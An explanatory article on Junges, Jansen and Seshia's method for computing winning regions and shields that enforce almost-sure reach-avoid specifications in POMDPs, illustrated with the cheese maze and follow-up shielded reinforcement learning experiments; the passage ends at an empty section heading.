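# How Junges, Jansen and Seshia enforce almost-sure reachability and safety in POMDPs

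## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the exact state of its world. Each action has a random outcome. After each action, the agent receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, which narrows down the state but may not identify it. Roboticists use POMDPs to plan navigation, grasping and exploration. Most methods are designed to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward on average. Such a policy can still occasionally lead to disaster, so where safety matters one may want a stronger guarantee that the agent never enters a bad state and eventually reaches its goal.

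*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes a method for working out where an agent can meet that guarantee, and for ensuring that it does so as it acts. Sebastian Junges and Sanjit Seshia were then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nils Jansen was at Radboud University in Nijmegen. They put a first version online in June 2020 and published the paper at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2021.

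### The cheese maze

Their running example is an old test problem, a maze of 11 cells with a piece of cheese in one of them. Five cells form the top row, and three corridors, each two cells long, run south from its ends and middle.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |

The states are the cells, and the actions are moves north, south, east and west, wherever a neighbouring cell exists. In this maze a move always succeeds. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look alike because each is open to the north and the south. Cells 2 and 4 also look alike, as do the three dead ends at the bottom. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

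A POMDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. An observation function assigns one observation to each state. Junges and colleagues assume that states with the same observation offer the same actions, and that all possible starting states have the same observation. This definition can also model noisy sensors. Chatterjee, Chmélik and colleagues (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*, make the sensor's reading part of the state, so the transition probabilities include the noise.

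A policy may use the whole history of observations and actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so in the maze it must behave the same way in cells 6, 7 and 8. Suppose the agent starts in 6 or 8 and does not know which. It has to go north, because the cell to the south is bad. A memoryless policy would then also go north in cell 7, so the agent would never reach the cheese. A policy with a little memory can reach the cheese by going north once, walking along the top row to cell 3, and then going south twice.

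Cells that look alike cause trouble only when they require different moves, however many of them there are. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) uses the same maze with only four observations, one for each direction the shortest path to the goal may take. An agent with those four observations reaches the goal as fast as one that sees its exact cell.

### Almost surely, and surely

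A reach-avoid specification consists of two sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A policy is winning if the agent reaches REACH with probability one and AVOID with probability zero. In the maze, REACH is {10} and AVOID is {9, 11}.

Reaching a goal almost surely, meaning with probability one, is a weaker requirement than reaching it surely. A memoryless policy can win from either top corner, cell 1 or cell 5, but only if it makes some moves at random. The way to the middle is east from cell 2 and west from cell 4, but the two cells look alike, so the policy tosses a coin in both to choose between east and west. An agent that starts in cell 1 moves to 2, and from there either on to 3 or back to 1 for another try. It could bounce between 1 and 2 forever, so it doesn't reach the cheese surely. It does reach it almost surely, because the chance of *n* wrong tosses in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero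 as *n* grows.

The AVOID half of the specification, by contrast, requires that no route to a bad state exist under the policy. Any such route would consist of finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the probability of reaching a bad state would be above the required zero.

### From beliefs to belief supports

Although the agent cannot see its state, it can keep track of a belief, the probability of each state given its past actions and observations. Let b be the belief before the agent takes action *a* and then observes *z*. For each state s′ that shows *z*, the new belief is

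b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, *a*, s′) / P(*z* | b, *a*),

where P(s, *a*, s′) is the probability that *a* leads from s to s′, and the denominator is the overall probability of observing *z*. States that do not show *z* get probability zero. A POMDP generally has infinitely many beliefs. An agent that knows it is in cell 6 or 8, for instance, may give cell 6 any probability between 0 and 1.

For a reach-avoid specification, the only relevant part of a belief is its support, the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Under a given policy, the probability of reaching a set of states from a belief is the average of the probabilities from the individual states, weighted by the belief. This average is zero only if the probability is zero from every state in the support, and one only if it is one from every state in the support. A finite POMDP has only finitely many belief supports.

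The exact transition probabilities don't matter either. Fixing a policy with finite memory removes all choices and turns the POMDP into a Markov chain, a purely random process. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, whether such a chain reaches a goal with probability one depends only on its graph, which records which transitions are possible. Suppose that every state the chain can visit has some path to the goal. Then there are a number of steps *n* and a probability *p* above zero such that, from any of these states, the chain reaches the goal within *n* steps with probability at least *p*. The chance of still missing the goal after *k* such rounds is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. A modeller can therefore misjudge every probability in the POMDP and still get the right answer, as long as the graph includes every possible transition and no impossible ones. The drawback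 is that a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad state rules out an action just as an even chance does.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give the exact update for belief supports. After action *a* and observation *z*, the new support contains every state that shows *z* and that *a* can reach from some state in the old support. An agent that knows only that it is in one of the three corridors has the support {6, 7, 8}. If it goes north, it can arrive in 1, 3 or 5. These cells look different, so the next observation tells the agent where it is, and the new support is {1}, {3} or {5}. If it goes south, it arrives in 9, 10 or 11, which look alike, so the new support is {9, 10, 11}.

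A slippery floor would change the first of these updates. If a move north could fail and leave the agent where it was, the agent might see the corridor again, and its support would still be {6, 7, 8}. It could keep trying and would almost surely get out, whether it slipped one time in ten or nine times in ten.

Junges and colleagues word this transition more loosely in their 2020 text, requiring only that some state in the old support lead to some state in the new one. Taken literally, this would allow a step south from {7} to end in {9, 10}. The exact update excludes that result, because an agent that knows it is in cell 7 can only arrive in cell 10.

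Using belief supports as states turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process, whose state the agent always knows. In the specification for this new process, a support counts as bad if any of its states is in AVOID, but as a goal only if all of its states are in REACH. For example, the support {9, 10, 11} is bad even though the agent may be at the cheese.

### Winning regions

A belief support is winning if some policy wins from it. A winning region is any set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them. A support contains only states that look alike, so the maze has just 20 belief supports, of which 14 are winning. The six losing supports are the sets of dead ends that include 9 or 11.

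One policy can win from every support in a winning region, because the agent always knows its current support and can follow the policy that wins from there. Policies that win from individual states cannot always be combined this way, because the agent may not know which state it is in. For example, two rooms might look the same and each have two doors. In one room, the goal is behind the left door and a bad state is behind the right, and in the other, they are swapped. The agent can win if it knows which room it is in, but otherwise neither door is safe, so two winning supports can have a losing union.

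If a policy wins from a support, it avoids the bad states and almost surely reaches the goal from every state in that support. The same policy also wins from any subset, since the agent can ignore its extra knowledge and act as if its support were the larger set. A program therefore needs to store only the winning supports that aren't contained in larger ones. In the maze, the 14 winning supports are the nonempty subsets of six sets: {1}, {3}, {5}, {2, 4}, {6, 7, 8} and {10}.

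Some winning regions are useless to an agent that has to stay inside them. The region that contains only {6, 7, 8} is winning, but every move from there leads out of it. Junges and colleagues call a region deadlock-free if each of its supports has at least one action whose every possible outcome stays in the region. The region made up of {1} and {2} is deadlock-free because the agent can walk back and forth between the two cells, but it would have to do so forever. A region is productive if each of its supports has a path to the goal along which no action can take the agent outside the region, whatever it observes. The supports {3}, {7} and {10} form such a region. Every productive region is also deadlock-free, and the maximal winning region is always productive.

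### Why the problem is hard

The number of supports is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of states. If *m* states share an observation, they form 2ᵐ − 1 supports, so 40 such states give more than a trillion. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that deciding whether the agent can reach a goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it in time exponential in the size of the POMDP, but no algorithm can do so in polynomial time on every input. With full observation, the problem takes only polynomial time and a memoryless policy suffices.

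They also showed that a winning policy may need exponential memory but never more, because remembering the current belief support is enough.

An example from the optimal-cost paper by Chatterjee and colleagues shows why an agent can need memory. The agent lands at random in one of several loops whose lengths are the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. All cells in the loops look alike. A special action can lead to the goal from the last cell of a loop, but leads to a bad state from any other cell. Since the agent does not know which loop it is in, it must count steps until it would be in the last cell whichever loop it landed in. With four loops (17 cells in all), it must count to 210, and with ten loops (129 cells), to 6,469,693,230.

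The same example shows a weakness of the almost-sure specification itself, which puts no limit on how long the agent takes. At each step of the wait, the agent has an even chance of being sent back to the start. It still succeeds with probability one, but with four loops the expected number of steps is already above 2²⁰⁰.

These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. In their robotics study, Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the running time from exponential in the number of states to exponential in the size of the largest support the agent can encounter. They tested three versions of a 23-state cheese maze that differed only in how uncertain the agent was of its position after a restart. The easiest took 0.22 seconds and the hardest 6.63. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015)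 observed that policies with little memory often suffice in practice. Finding a memoryless policy is NP-complete, which is still hard but within reach of modern logic solvers. Junges and colleagues built their search on this approach.

Maximising reward is harder. Junges and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every POMDP. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger report that computing the highest probability of reaching a goal, or even approximating it, is also undecidable. These problems depend on the exact probabilities in a belief, so an algorithm cannot replace the infinitely many beliefs with finitely many supports. Practical solvers that maximise discounted reward, in which later gains count for less, can come close to an almost-sure guarantee. But to push a probability near 0 or 1, they need precise transition probabilities and a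 discount factor close to 1, which slows them drastically.

### The three problems

Junges and colleagues split their task into three problems. Problem 1 is to decide whether a single belief is winning and, if so, to find a winning policy. Problem 2 is to find the maximal winning region, which would solve Problem 1 for every belief. Problem 3 is to find a productive winning region that is large but need not be maximal.

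The third problem matters most for an agent that is still learning. A single winning policy would keep the agent safe but determine its every action, while a large winning region lets it explore freely as long as actions that might lead outside the region are blocked. The problem does not specify how large the region must be. The goal supports alone form a productive winning region, so an algorithm can meet the formal requirement trivially, and only experiments can show whether the regions it finds are large enough to be useful.

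## How does the SAT-based algorithm find a winning region?

The algorithm searches for memoryless policies, which are simple enough for a logic solver to find directly, instead of listing the POMDP's belief supports. It uses each policy it finds to build the next, and the combined policies can use far more memory than any of their parts.

### One memoryless policy

The search for a single policy comes from the SAT paper by Chatterjee and colleagues. They showed that a memoryless policy's exact action probabilities don't affect whether it wins, as long as the same actions stay possible. A solver therefore only has to decide which actions to allow for each observation. In the cheese maze, there are just 567 ways to do this. A policy reaches the goal almost surely exactly when every state it can lead to has a path to the goal along allowed actions. Such a path never needs more steps than there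 are states, because any loop can be removed.

Junges and colleagues adapted the resulting formula to include bad states and a starting support with several states. It has three groups of true-or-false variables:

- A(*z*, *a*) means that the policy allows action *a* after observation *z*.
- C(s) means that the agent can reach state s under the policy.
- P(s, *j*) means that allowed actions can take the agent from s to the goal within *j* steps. (It is unrelated to the transition probability P(s, *a*, s′).)

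The user chooses a maximum path length *k*. In the constraints below, obs(s) is the observation in state s, s′ is any possible next state after taking action *a* in s, and ⋁ means "at least one of".

| Constraint | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach every starting state. | C(s), for each s in the starting support |
| The policy allows at least one action for each observation. | ⋁ₐ A(*z*, *a*) |
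| The agent cannot reach a bad state. | ¬C(s), for each s in AVOID |
| If the agent can reach s, it can reach every outcome of every action allowed there. | C(s) ∧ A(obs(s), *a*) → C(s′), for every s′ |
| Every state it can reach, other than a goal, has a path to the goal. | C(s) → P(s, *k*) |
| Only goal states have a path of length zero. | ¬P(s, 0), for each s outside REACH |
| A longer path consists of one allowed step and a shorter path. | P(s, *j*) ↔ ⋁ₐ (A(obs(s), *a*) ∧ ⋁ P(s′, *j* − 1)) |

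If a SAT solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the A variables describe a winning policy. This holds for any *k*. If the solver proves that no such values exist, there may still be a winning policy with longer paths, unless *k* was at least the number of states. (Junges and colleagues cite this theorem with its two directions swapped.)

In the maze, suppose the starting states are cells 1 and 5. They look different, so they do not form a belief support, but the formula can still require one policy that wins from both. One such policy goes east from cell 1, west from cell 5, and south from cells 3 and 7. In cells 2 and 4, which look alike, it must allow both east and west, which gives the coin toss described earlier. A policy that only had to win from cell 1 could always go east there. The shortest path from a corner to the cheese has four steps, so the formula has a solution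 for *k* = 4 but not for *k* = 3.

From the support {6, 8}, the formula has no solution for any *k*, because the agent must move differently in cell 7 than in the cells that look the same. The third constraint rules out "south" in all three corridors, and the agent cannot reach the cheese without moving south. Randomising does not help, because the A variables already cover policies that mix actions.

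### What the one-shot method needs to know in advance

The user has to choose *k*, and the number of clauses in the formula grows in proportion to it. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest starting with a small *k* and raising it if the solver finds nothing. For their Hallway problems, in which a robot crosses a grid with traps, they chose *k* by inspecting each problem, and it rose from 14 on the smallest grid to 45 on the largest one they solved.

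The user also has to choose the amount of memory in advance. To search for policies with *m* memory states, the user can make *m* copies of every POMDP state, one for each memory state, and look for a memoryless policy in the enlarged POMDP. Chatterjee and colleagues used a variant in which the action depends only on the memory state, and observations only affect how the memory state is updated. The Hallway problems needed two memory states, and their Escape problems, where a robot must evade a moving pursuer, needed five. If the user chooses too few memory states, the search finds no policy, while choosing more than necessary makes the formula larger.

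Even a successful search covers only one starting belief. The resulting policy specifies actions only for the belief supports it may visit, so it gives a learning agent no guidance in the others.

### Shortcuts

The policy in a solution wins from every state where C is true, not just from the chosen start, and therefore from any set of those states that look alike. The solution for cells 1 and 5 makes C true in cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10, which gives the winning supports {1}, {3}, {5}, {2, 4}, {7} and {10}.

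Junges and colleagues reuse such a policy by adding a shortcut, a new action that is available in every state. The shortcut leads directly to the goal from states where the old policy wins, and directly to a bad state from all others. It lets a memoryless policy achieve more, but the maximal winning region stays the same, because wherever an agent could safely take the shortcut, it could also follow the old policy.

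With this shortcut, {6, 8} becomes winnable. The new policy goes north in the corridors and takes the shortcut in cells 1 and 5. Without the shortcut action, this amounts to a policy with memory that goes north in the corridors before the switch and south after it. Cell 7 no longer causes a conflict, because the agent enters it only after switching.

Each policy needs its own shortcut. In the earlier example of two look-alike rooms with swapped doors, a different policy wins from each room. If both policies shared a shortcut, it would wrongly appear to save an agent that doesn't know which room it is in. With separate shortcuts, the agent cannot use either, because each shortcut is fatal in one of the rooms.

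### Repeating the search

Algorithm 1 in the paper turns this into a loop:

1. Store the goal states, grouped by observation, as the first winning supports.
2. Run the solver to find a policy that wins from some support not yet covered.
3. For each observation, store the set of states where C is true.
4. Add a shortcut for the new policy and return to step 2. Stop when the solver proves that there is no such policy.

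The formula no longer fixes a starting support. Instead, a new variable U(*z*) represents whether the policy adds anything for observation *z*, and at least one U must be true. If the algorithm has stored nothing for *z*, U(*z*) requires only one state where C is true. Otherwise, for each stored set, C must be true in some state outside it. For example, once {7} is stored for the corridors, a new policy adds something there only if it wins from 6 or 8.

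Without a fixed start, the solver can also set C to true in states that the agent would never reach from one particular start. The constraints only ensure that the policy wins from every state where C is true, which is what a search for winning regions needs.

In the maze, two policies can be enough. The first wins from the corners, as above, and the second goes north from {6, 7, 8} and takes the first policy's shortcut in 1, 3 or 5. The stored sets then cover the whole maximal winning region, so a last call to the solver finds nothing new and the loop ends. The loop ends on every finite POMDP because each round adds at least one support and there are only finitely many.

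### Ranks instead of path lengths

Algorithm 1 also removes the bound *k*. It replaces all the P variables with one real number R(s) per state, called its rank, and a single constraint, number 7 in the paper:

C(s) → ⋁ₐ (A(obs(s), *a*) ∧ ⋁ R(s) > R(s′)), for each s outside REACH and AVOID.

The constraint requires that in every non-goal state where the policy wins (C is true), some allowed action has a possible outcome with a lower rank. If the agent gets the lower-ranked outcome each time, its rank keeps falling, so it never returns to a state. Since there are finitely many states, it must eventually reach a goal state. In the maze, suitable ranks are 0 for cell 10, 1 for cell 7, 2 for cell 3, 3 for cells 2 and 4, and 4 for the corners.

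Only the order of the ranks matters, so they need not equal the number of steps to the goal, and the formula has the same size however long the path is. A SAT solver cannot compare numbers, so Junges and colleagues use an SMT solver.

### Shortcuts inside the formula

Algorithm 1 builds a new POMDP and a new formula in every round, which is slow. It also misses some simple policies that act first and take a shortcut afterwards.

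For example, suppose that two neighbouring cells look alike to the agent. In the upper cell, the agent has to go west, and the algorithm has already stored a policy that does so. In the lower cell, going west leads to a bad state, so the agent has to go north first. Going north twice also leads to a bad state. A memoryless policy that allowed the shortcut to the stored policy in the upper cell would also allow it in the lower one, so the agent needs to remember whether it has already moved.

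Algorithm 2 solves both problems by leaving the POMDP unchanged and expressing the shortcuts with three more groups of variables. F(*z*) means that after observation *z*, the policy takes one action and then switches to a shortcut. D(*s*) means that the agent may be in state *s* just after such a switch. I(*z*) is the integer index of the support that the shortcut uses, out of those stored for *z*. The paper's constraints 8 to 13 are as follows:

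| No. | Constraint | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The policy allows some action for each observation, and no bad state occurs before or after a switch. | ⋁ₐ A(*z*, *a*); ¬C(s) ∧ ¬D(s), for each s in AVOID |
| 9 | Without a switch, the policy must also win from every outcome. | C(s) ∧ A(obs(s), *a*) ∧ ¬F(obs(s)) → C(s′), for every s′ |
| 10 | With a switch, every outcome needs a shortcut. | C(s) ∧ A(obs(s), *a*) ∧ F(obs(s)) → D(s′), for every s′ |
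| 11 | The shortcut must use a support that the algorithm has stored. | D(s) → I(obs(s)) > 0; I(*z*) is at most the number of supports stored for *z* |
| 12 | That support must contain the agent's state. | D(s) → I(obs(s)) ≠ *i*, for each stored support *i* that lacks s |
| 13 | Some outcome has a lower rank, or the policy switches. | C(s) → F(obs(s)) ∨ ⋁ₐ (A(obs(s), *a*) ∧ ⋁ R(s) > R(s′)) |

In the example, the solver can now allow "north", set F to true for the shared observation, and point I to the stored support that contains the upper cell. The same method works for all three corridors in the maze. C is true in 6, 7 and 8, the policy goes north and switches, D is true in 1, 3 and 5, and I points to the stored support for each of those cells.

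There is only one value of I per observation because the agent sees only the observation. All the states with the same observation that the agent may be in after a switch must therefore lie in one stored support. This requirement keeps the two-room case sound because the algorithm stores each room separately, so neither stored support contains both rooms.

### Algorithm 3

The version that Junges and colleagues ran in their experiments adds four improvements.

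After the solver finds a policy, the algorithm tries to extend it before storing anything. It fixes the actions that gave a new winning support and runs the solver again to look for further states and actions compatible with them. Suppose the first policy in the maze wins only from cell 2, by going east there and south from 3 and 7. The algorithm can keep those choices and also allow "west" in cells 2 and 4, which makes the policy win from {2, 4}. It repeats this until the solver finds no extension.

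The algorithm also avoids rebuilding the formula every round. An incremental solver keeps the constraints on a stack, with the POMDP's constraints at the bottom, those for the stored supports above them, and the requirement to find a new support on top. After each round, the algorithm removes the old requirement, adds constraints for the new supports, and puts a new requirement on top. It refreshes the whole formula from time to time to clear out clutter. Further constraints let a policy take a shortcut either immediately or after its next action.

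The last improvement handles easy cases without the solver. A graph search first treats the POMDP as if the agent could see its state. If every policy from a state still risks reaching a bad state, that state is losing. If every policy from it almost surely reaches the goal, it can be treated as a goal. The search then looks for an observation with a single action that leads into the known winning region from every state with that observation, and the algorithm adds all those states as one winning support. The two steps alternate until they yield nothing more, and take only polynomial time. In the maze, once the algorithm knows that cells 1, 3 and 5 are winning, it can add {6, 7, 8} this way, because north leads from each corridor into one of those cells.

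### Stopping early and stopping short

Junges and colleagues state in a theorem that Algorithm 2 has a productive winning region after every round. The goal supports form such a region at the start. Each new policy allows only actions whose outcomes are states where the policy also wins or states in a stored support, so the agent never has to leave the enlarged region. From any newly added state, a path of falling ranks leads either to the goal or to a switch into a support from an earlier round, which already had a path to the goal. Adding supports cannot break the older paths, because an action that stayed inside the smaller region also stays inside the larger one.

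A user can therefore stop the algorithm after any round and use the region found so far. For users who only want a policy from one starting belief, Junges and colleagues add a check at the beginning of each round. The check temporarily sets C to true in all the starting states and ends the search if the solver finds a solution.

The final region may not be maximal. The algorithm works upwards from the goal, and a shortcut can lead only to supports it has already stored, so it can miss two supports that are winning only because of each other. In the example with the look-alike cells, suppose that going north from the lower cell fails half the time and sends the agent back to a starting cell, which looks different and whose only exit leads to the lower cell. The agent can win from both cells by trying again each time it is sent back. But Algorithm 2 cannot store the starting cell before the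 lower one, and until the starting cell is stored, the policy cannot switch to a shortcut after going north. A policy without shortcuts also fails, because it would have to act alike in the upper and lower cells, so the search ends without storing either support.

An algorithm could avoid this by working downwards, starting with all supports and discarding the losing ones. The two supports would then both remain. But to discard a support, the algorithm would have to show that no policy wins from it, and the number of policies can be doubly exponential in the number of states. Junges and colleagues chose to work upwards so that the solver could find the simple policies first.

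With enough memory, the search is complete. In the last example, one bit is enough, to record whether the agent has just gone north from the lower cell. With two copies of every state, one for each value of the bit, a memoryless policy can go north when the bit is 0 and west when it is 1, and reset the bit in the starting cell. The algorithm would find the maximal region if it had one copy of each state for every belief support, but that brings back the exponential growth that the method was designed to avoid. The shortcuts often make copying unnecessary, because each round can add a step of memory without enlarging the POMDP.

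## What does the shield guarantee, and under what assumptions?

Once the algorithm has computed a winning region, a program called a shield can use it to filter the agent's actions. Before each move, the shield works out which belief supports each action could lead to from the current one, and permits an action only if all of them lie in the region. The agent can choose among the permitted actions by any method, including a neural network that is still learning.

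Let W be a productive winning region, and let post(B, *a*) contain every belief support that can follow support B after action *a*, one for each possible observation. Junges and colleagues define a shield as a function ν that gives each winning support B a set of actions such that

ν(B) ⊆ {*a* : post(B, *a*) ⊆ W}.

With the maximal winning region of the cheese maze, the largest such shield works as follows in the corridors:

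| Belief support | Outcomes of north | Outcomes of south | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {7} | {3} | {10} | north, south |
| {6, 8} | {1} or {5} | {9, 11} | north |
| {6, 7, 8} | {1}, {3} or {5} | {9, 10, 11} | north |

An agent with the support {6, 7, 8} may be in cell 7, one step from the cheese, but the shield still blocks "south". If the agent goes north and finds itself in cell 3, it can return to cell 7 with the support {7}, and the shield then lets it go south.

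A smaller region makes the shield stricter. If W contained only {3}, {7} and {10}, the shield would permit only "south" in cell 3, because moving east or west leads outside W. With the maximal region, the shield permits all three moves.

Junges and colleagues point out that earlier shields for fully observed systems could not handle partial observability or guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. In the maze, such a shield would have to know which corridor the agent is in. An earlier method by Wonhong Nam and Rajeev Alur covered partial observability and reaching a goal, but not random outcomes.

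### Two guarantees

First, the shield guarantees that an agent starting in W and taking only permitted actions never enters a bad state. Every permitted action leads to a support in W, no support in W contains a bad state, and the agent's true state is always in its support. The guarantee holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, so even a badly trained network is safe. A user who only wants to avoid bad states can use a deadlock-free region even if it is not productive.

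The second guarantee, that the agent almost surely reaches the goal, needs a further condition. An agent in the maze could obey the shield and still walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. Junges and colleagues therefore require the policy to be fair, meaning that it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any belief support it visits infinitely often. Their theorem (Theorem 1 in the 2020 text, Theorem 2 in the conference version) states that every fair policy that obeys the shield wins from every winning support. They note that a policy that randomises over all actions is fair, and that most reinforcement learning policies are therefore fair.

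Their proof sketch runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fair policy obeys the shield but does not win. Since it cannot reach a bad state, it must have a positive probability of never reaching the goal.
2. Fixing the policy gives a Markov chain. A finite chain almost surely ends up in a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that it cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other.
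3. Suppose that one of these components contains no goal state. Since W is productive, there is a path from any support in the component to the goal.
4. The policy keeps taking the actions on this path, so the chain can reach the goal from inside the component. The goal must then belong to the component, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 works only if the shield permits the actions on the path, and the subset sign in the definition doesn't guarantee that it does. For example, a shield for the maze could permit only "east" in {1} and only "west" in {2}. Both moves stay in the region, so the shield fits the definition. Any policy that obeys this shield from cell 1 never has more than one permitted action, so it is fair, but it never reaches the cheese. The theorem needs the largest shield, which permits every action that stays in W.

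The sketch also treats the belief support as the agent's state, but the definition of fairness is slightly too weak to justify this. Suppose an agent is in one of two look-alike rooms, A and B, and can either pull a lever or walk. Pulling the lever in A takes it to the goal half the time. Otherwise, either action takes it to the other room. The support stays {A, B} until the agent reaches the goal. A policy that alternates between the two actions, pulling first, is fair because it takes both infinitely often. But if the agent starts in B, it always pulls the lever in B and walks in A, so it never reaches the goal.

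The argument holds under a stronger condition, that the policy always gives each permitted action at least some fixed probability ε. In a region built by the algorithm, every state in every support has a path of permitted actions to the goal, because the constraint on ranks applies to each state separately. If no path needs more than *n* steps and every possible transition has probability at least *p*, the probability of reaching the goal within the next *n* steps is always at least (ε*p*)ⁿ, so the agent almost surely reaches it eventually. An agent that picks uniformly among the permitted actions meets the stronger condition.

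A trained agent may not reach the goal, even with a shield. Many learning algorithms try random actions during training, but users often switch this off afterwards, so the agent always takes the action it rates highest. With the shield, such a policy still avoids every bad state, but it may settle into a loop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an unshielded agent that had to cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It learned to stay in a corner that the robots never visit and did not go to the goal.

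### No limit on time, no promise of reward

The almost-sure specification sets no time limit, so even a policy that meets the stronger condition can take a long time. In the maze, an agent that starts with the support {6, 8} can reach the cheese in 5 moves, but it needs 37 on average if it picks uniformly at random among the permitted actions. Carr and colleagues note that one can also compute shields for specifications that limit the number of steps.

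The shield also does not account for rewards, and following it can lower them. In the Refuel test problem, a rover with uncertain movements must cross a grid without running out of energy. The shield makes it turn back to recharge before it could get stranded, so it may need several attempts to cross. When Carr and colleagues ended each run after only a few steps, an unshielded agent sometimes collected more reward. It risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent ran out of time. The difference faded with longer runs.

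### The model's graph has to be right

Since a winning region depends only on the graph of the POMDP, a user can build the shield without knowing any probabilities or rewards. Carr and colleagues worked out how accurate the graph has to be. Let P be the true transition function and P′ the one in the user's model. For all states s and s′ and every action *a*, the shield's guarantees carry over to the real system under these conditions:

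| Specification | Condition on the model |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal and avoid bad states | P(s, *a*, s′) > 0 ⇔ P′(s, *a*, s′) > 0 |
| Only avoid bad states | P(s, *a*, s′) > 0 ⇒ P′(s, *a*, s′) > 0 |

For the full specification, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. For avoidance alone, it must contain all of them but may contain others as well. (The sentence that introduces the second result in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is right.)

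A missing transition can be dangerous. Suppose the floor of cell 6 slopes, so an agent trying to go north occasionally slides south into cell 9. If the model leaves this out, the shield permits "north" from {6, 8}, and the agent sometimes enters a bad state. With the correct graph, the shield would not let the agent enter cell 6, because no action there is safe.

A transition that is in the model but never happens in reality doesn't affect avoidance, because the shield has still checked every outcome that can really occur. But it can keep the agent from its goal. Suppose that in the model, a move south from cell 3 sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, but in reality a locked gate makes it fail every time. The agent stays safe and keeps trying, but never reaches the cheese.

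A modeller who cares only about safety can therefore include every transition that might be possible, but this makes the shield stricter. For example, if the model included a slide from cell 6 into cell 9 that could never happen, the shield would close off that corridor unnecessarily. A modeller who also wants the agent to reach the goal can't rely on this approach, because adding a false transition can break the guarantee, as can omitting a real one. Later work still requires a correct graph. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) warn that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the graph is wrong.

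### The belief support has to be complete

The shield also needs the agent's current belief support. A program can compute it exactly from the graph, the starting support, and the actions and observations so far. If the support does not include the agent's true state, the shield may allow a fatal action.

A shield can miss a danger when the planner approximates beliefs by sampling. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, which represents a belief as a collection of sampled states called particles. In the paper's example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell at a time but sometimes overshoots by one. The robot is in the second or third cell of a row, with an obstacle in the fifth. The shield should block "east" because the robot could slide from the third cell into the obstacle. If no particle were in the third cell, the check would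 not detect this danger.

Sheng and colleagues concede that approximate beliefs might miss unsafe states, but argue that a large enough set of particles can still offer safety guarantees. A larger set makes a miss less likely but cannot rule one out. With 10,000 independent samples, the number they drew for the starting belief, a state with a one-in-a-million probability would be absent 99% of the time. In their experiments, the robot never entered an unsafe state in any test where they could compute a shield, while the planner without a shield did so in every problem. These results were averages over ten runs, too few to reveal rare failures.

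### The first tests with deep reinforcement learning

In a 2023 AAAI paper, Carr and colleagues say they were the first to combine shields for POMDPs with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. They used five learning algorithms and six simulated grid problems from the 2021 paper. At each step, the program removed the blocked actions from the network's choices.

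The table shows how often an agent trained with REINFORCE, one of the five algorithms, violated the specification. The numbers are averages across the six problems for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
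| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded agent broke the rules in 63% of its training episodes and still broke them after training. The shielded agent never broke them, as the theory predicts. This result confirms that the software works, but it doesn't test the assumptions about the graph, because the researchers computed the shields from the same models they used as environments.

The last two rows concern an agent that trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When the researchers then removed the shield abruptly, the agent often made fatal mistakes because it had never experienced their consequences. In the gradual version, they applied the shield with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent received a few penalties while the shield still prevented most accidents. Part of the drop to 27 violations is due to the shield being active for longer. But the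 agent also had far fewer violations after training, which suggests that it had learned to imitate the shield, although its safety was no longer guaranteed.

Shields often made learning faster, too. In the Obstacle problem, where an agent crosses a grid of traps and can see only whether it is on a trap or at the exit, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. A shielded one reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it soon received the reward for getting there. Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent the belief support and the list of actions the shield would permit, as extra inputs to its network. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the observations.

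The shield helped only a little in Evade, where the agent must reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% of the time with one. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows unlimited time, because the researchers stopped each episode after 350 steps. The shield also often blocked nothing, and the collisions it did prevent would rarely have happened without it.

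### Shields from learned models

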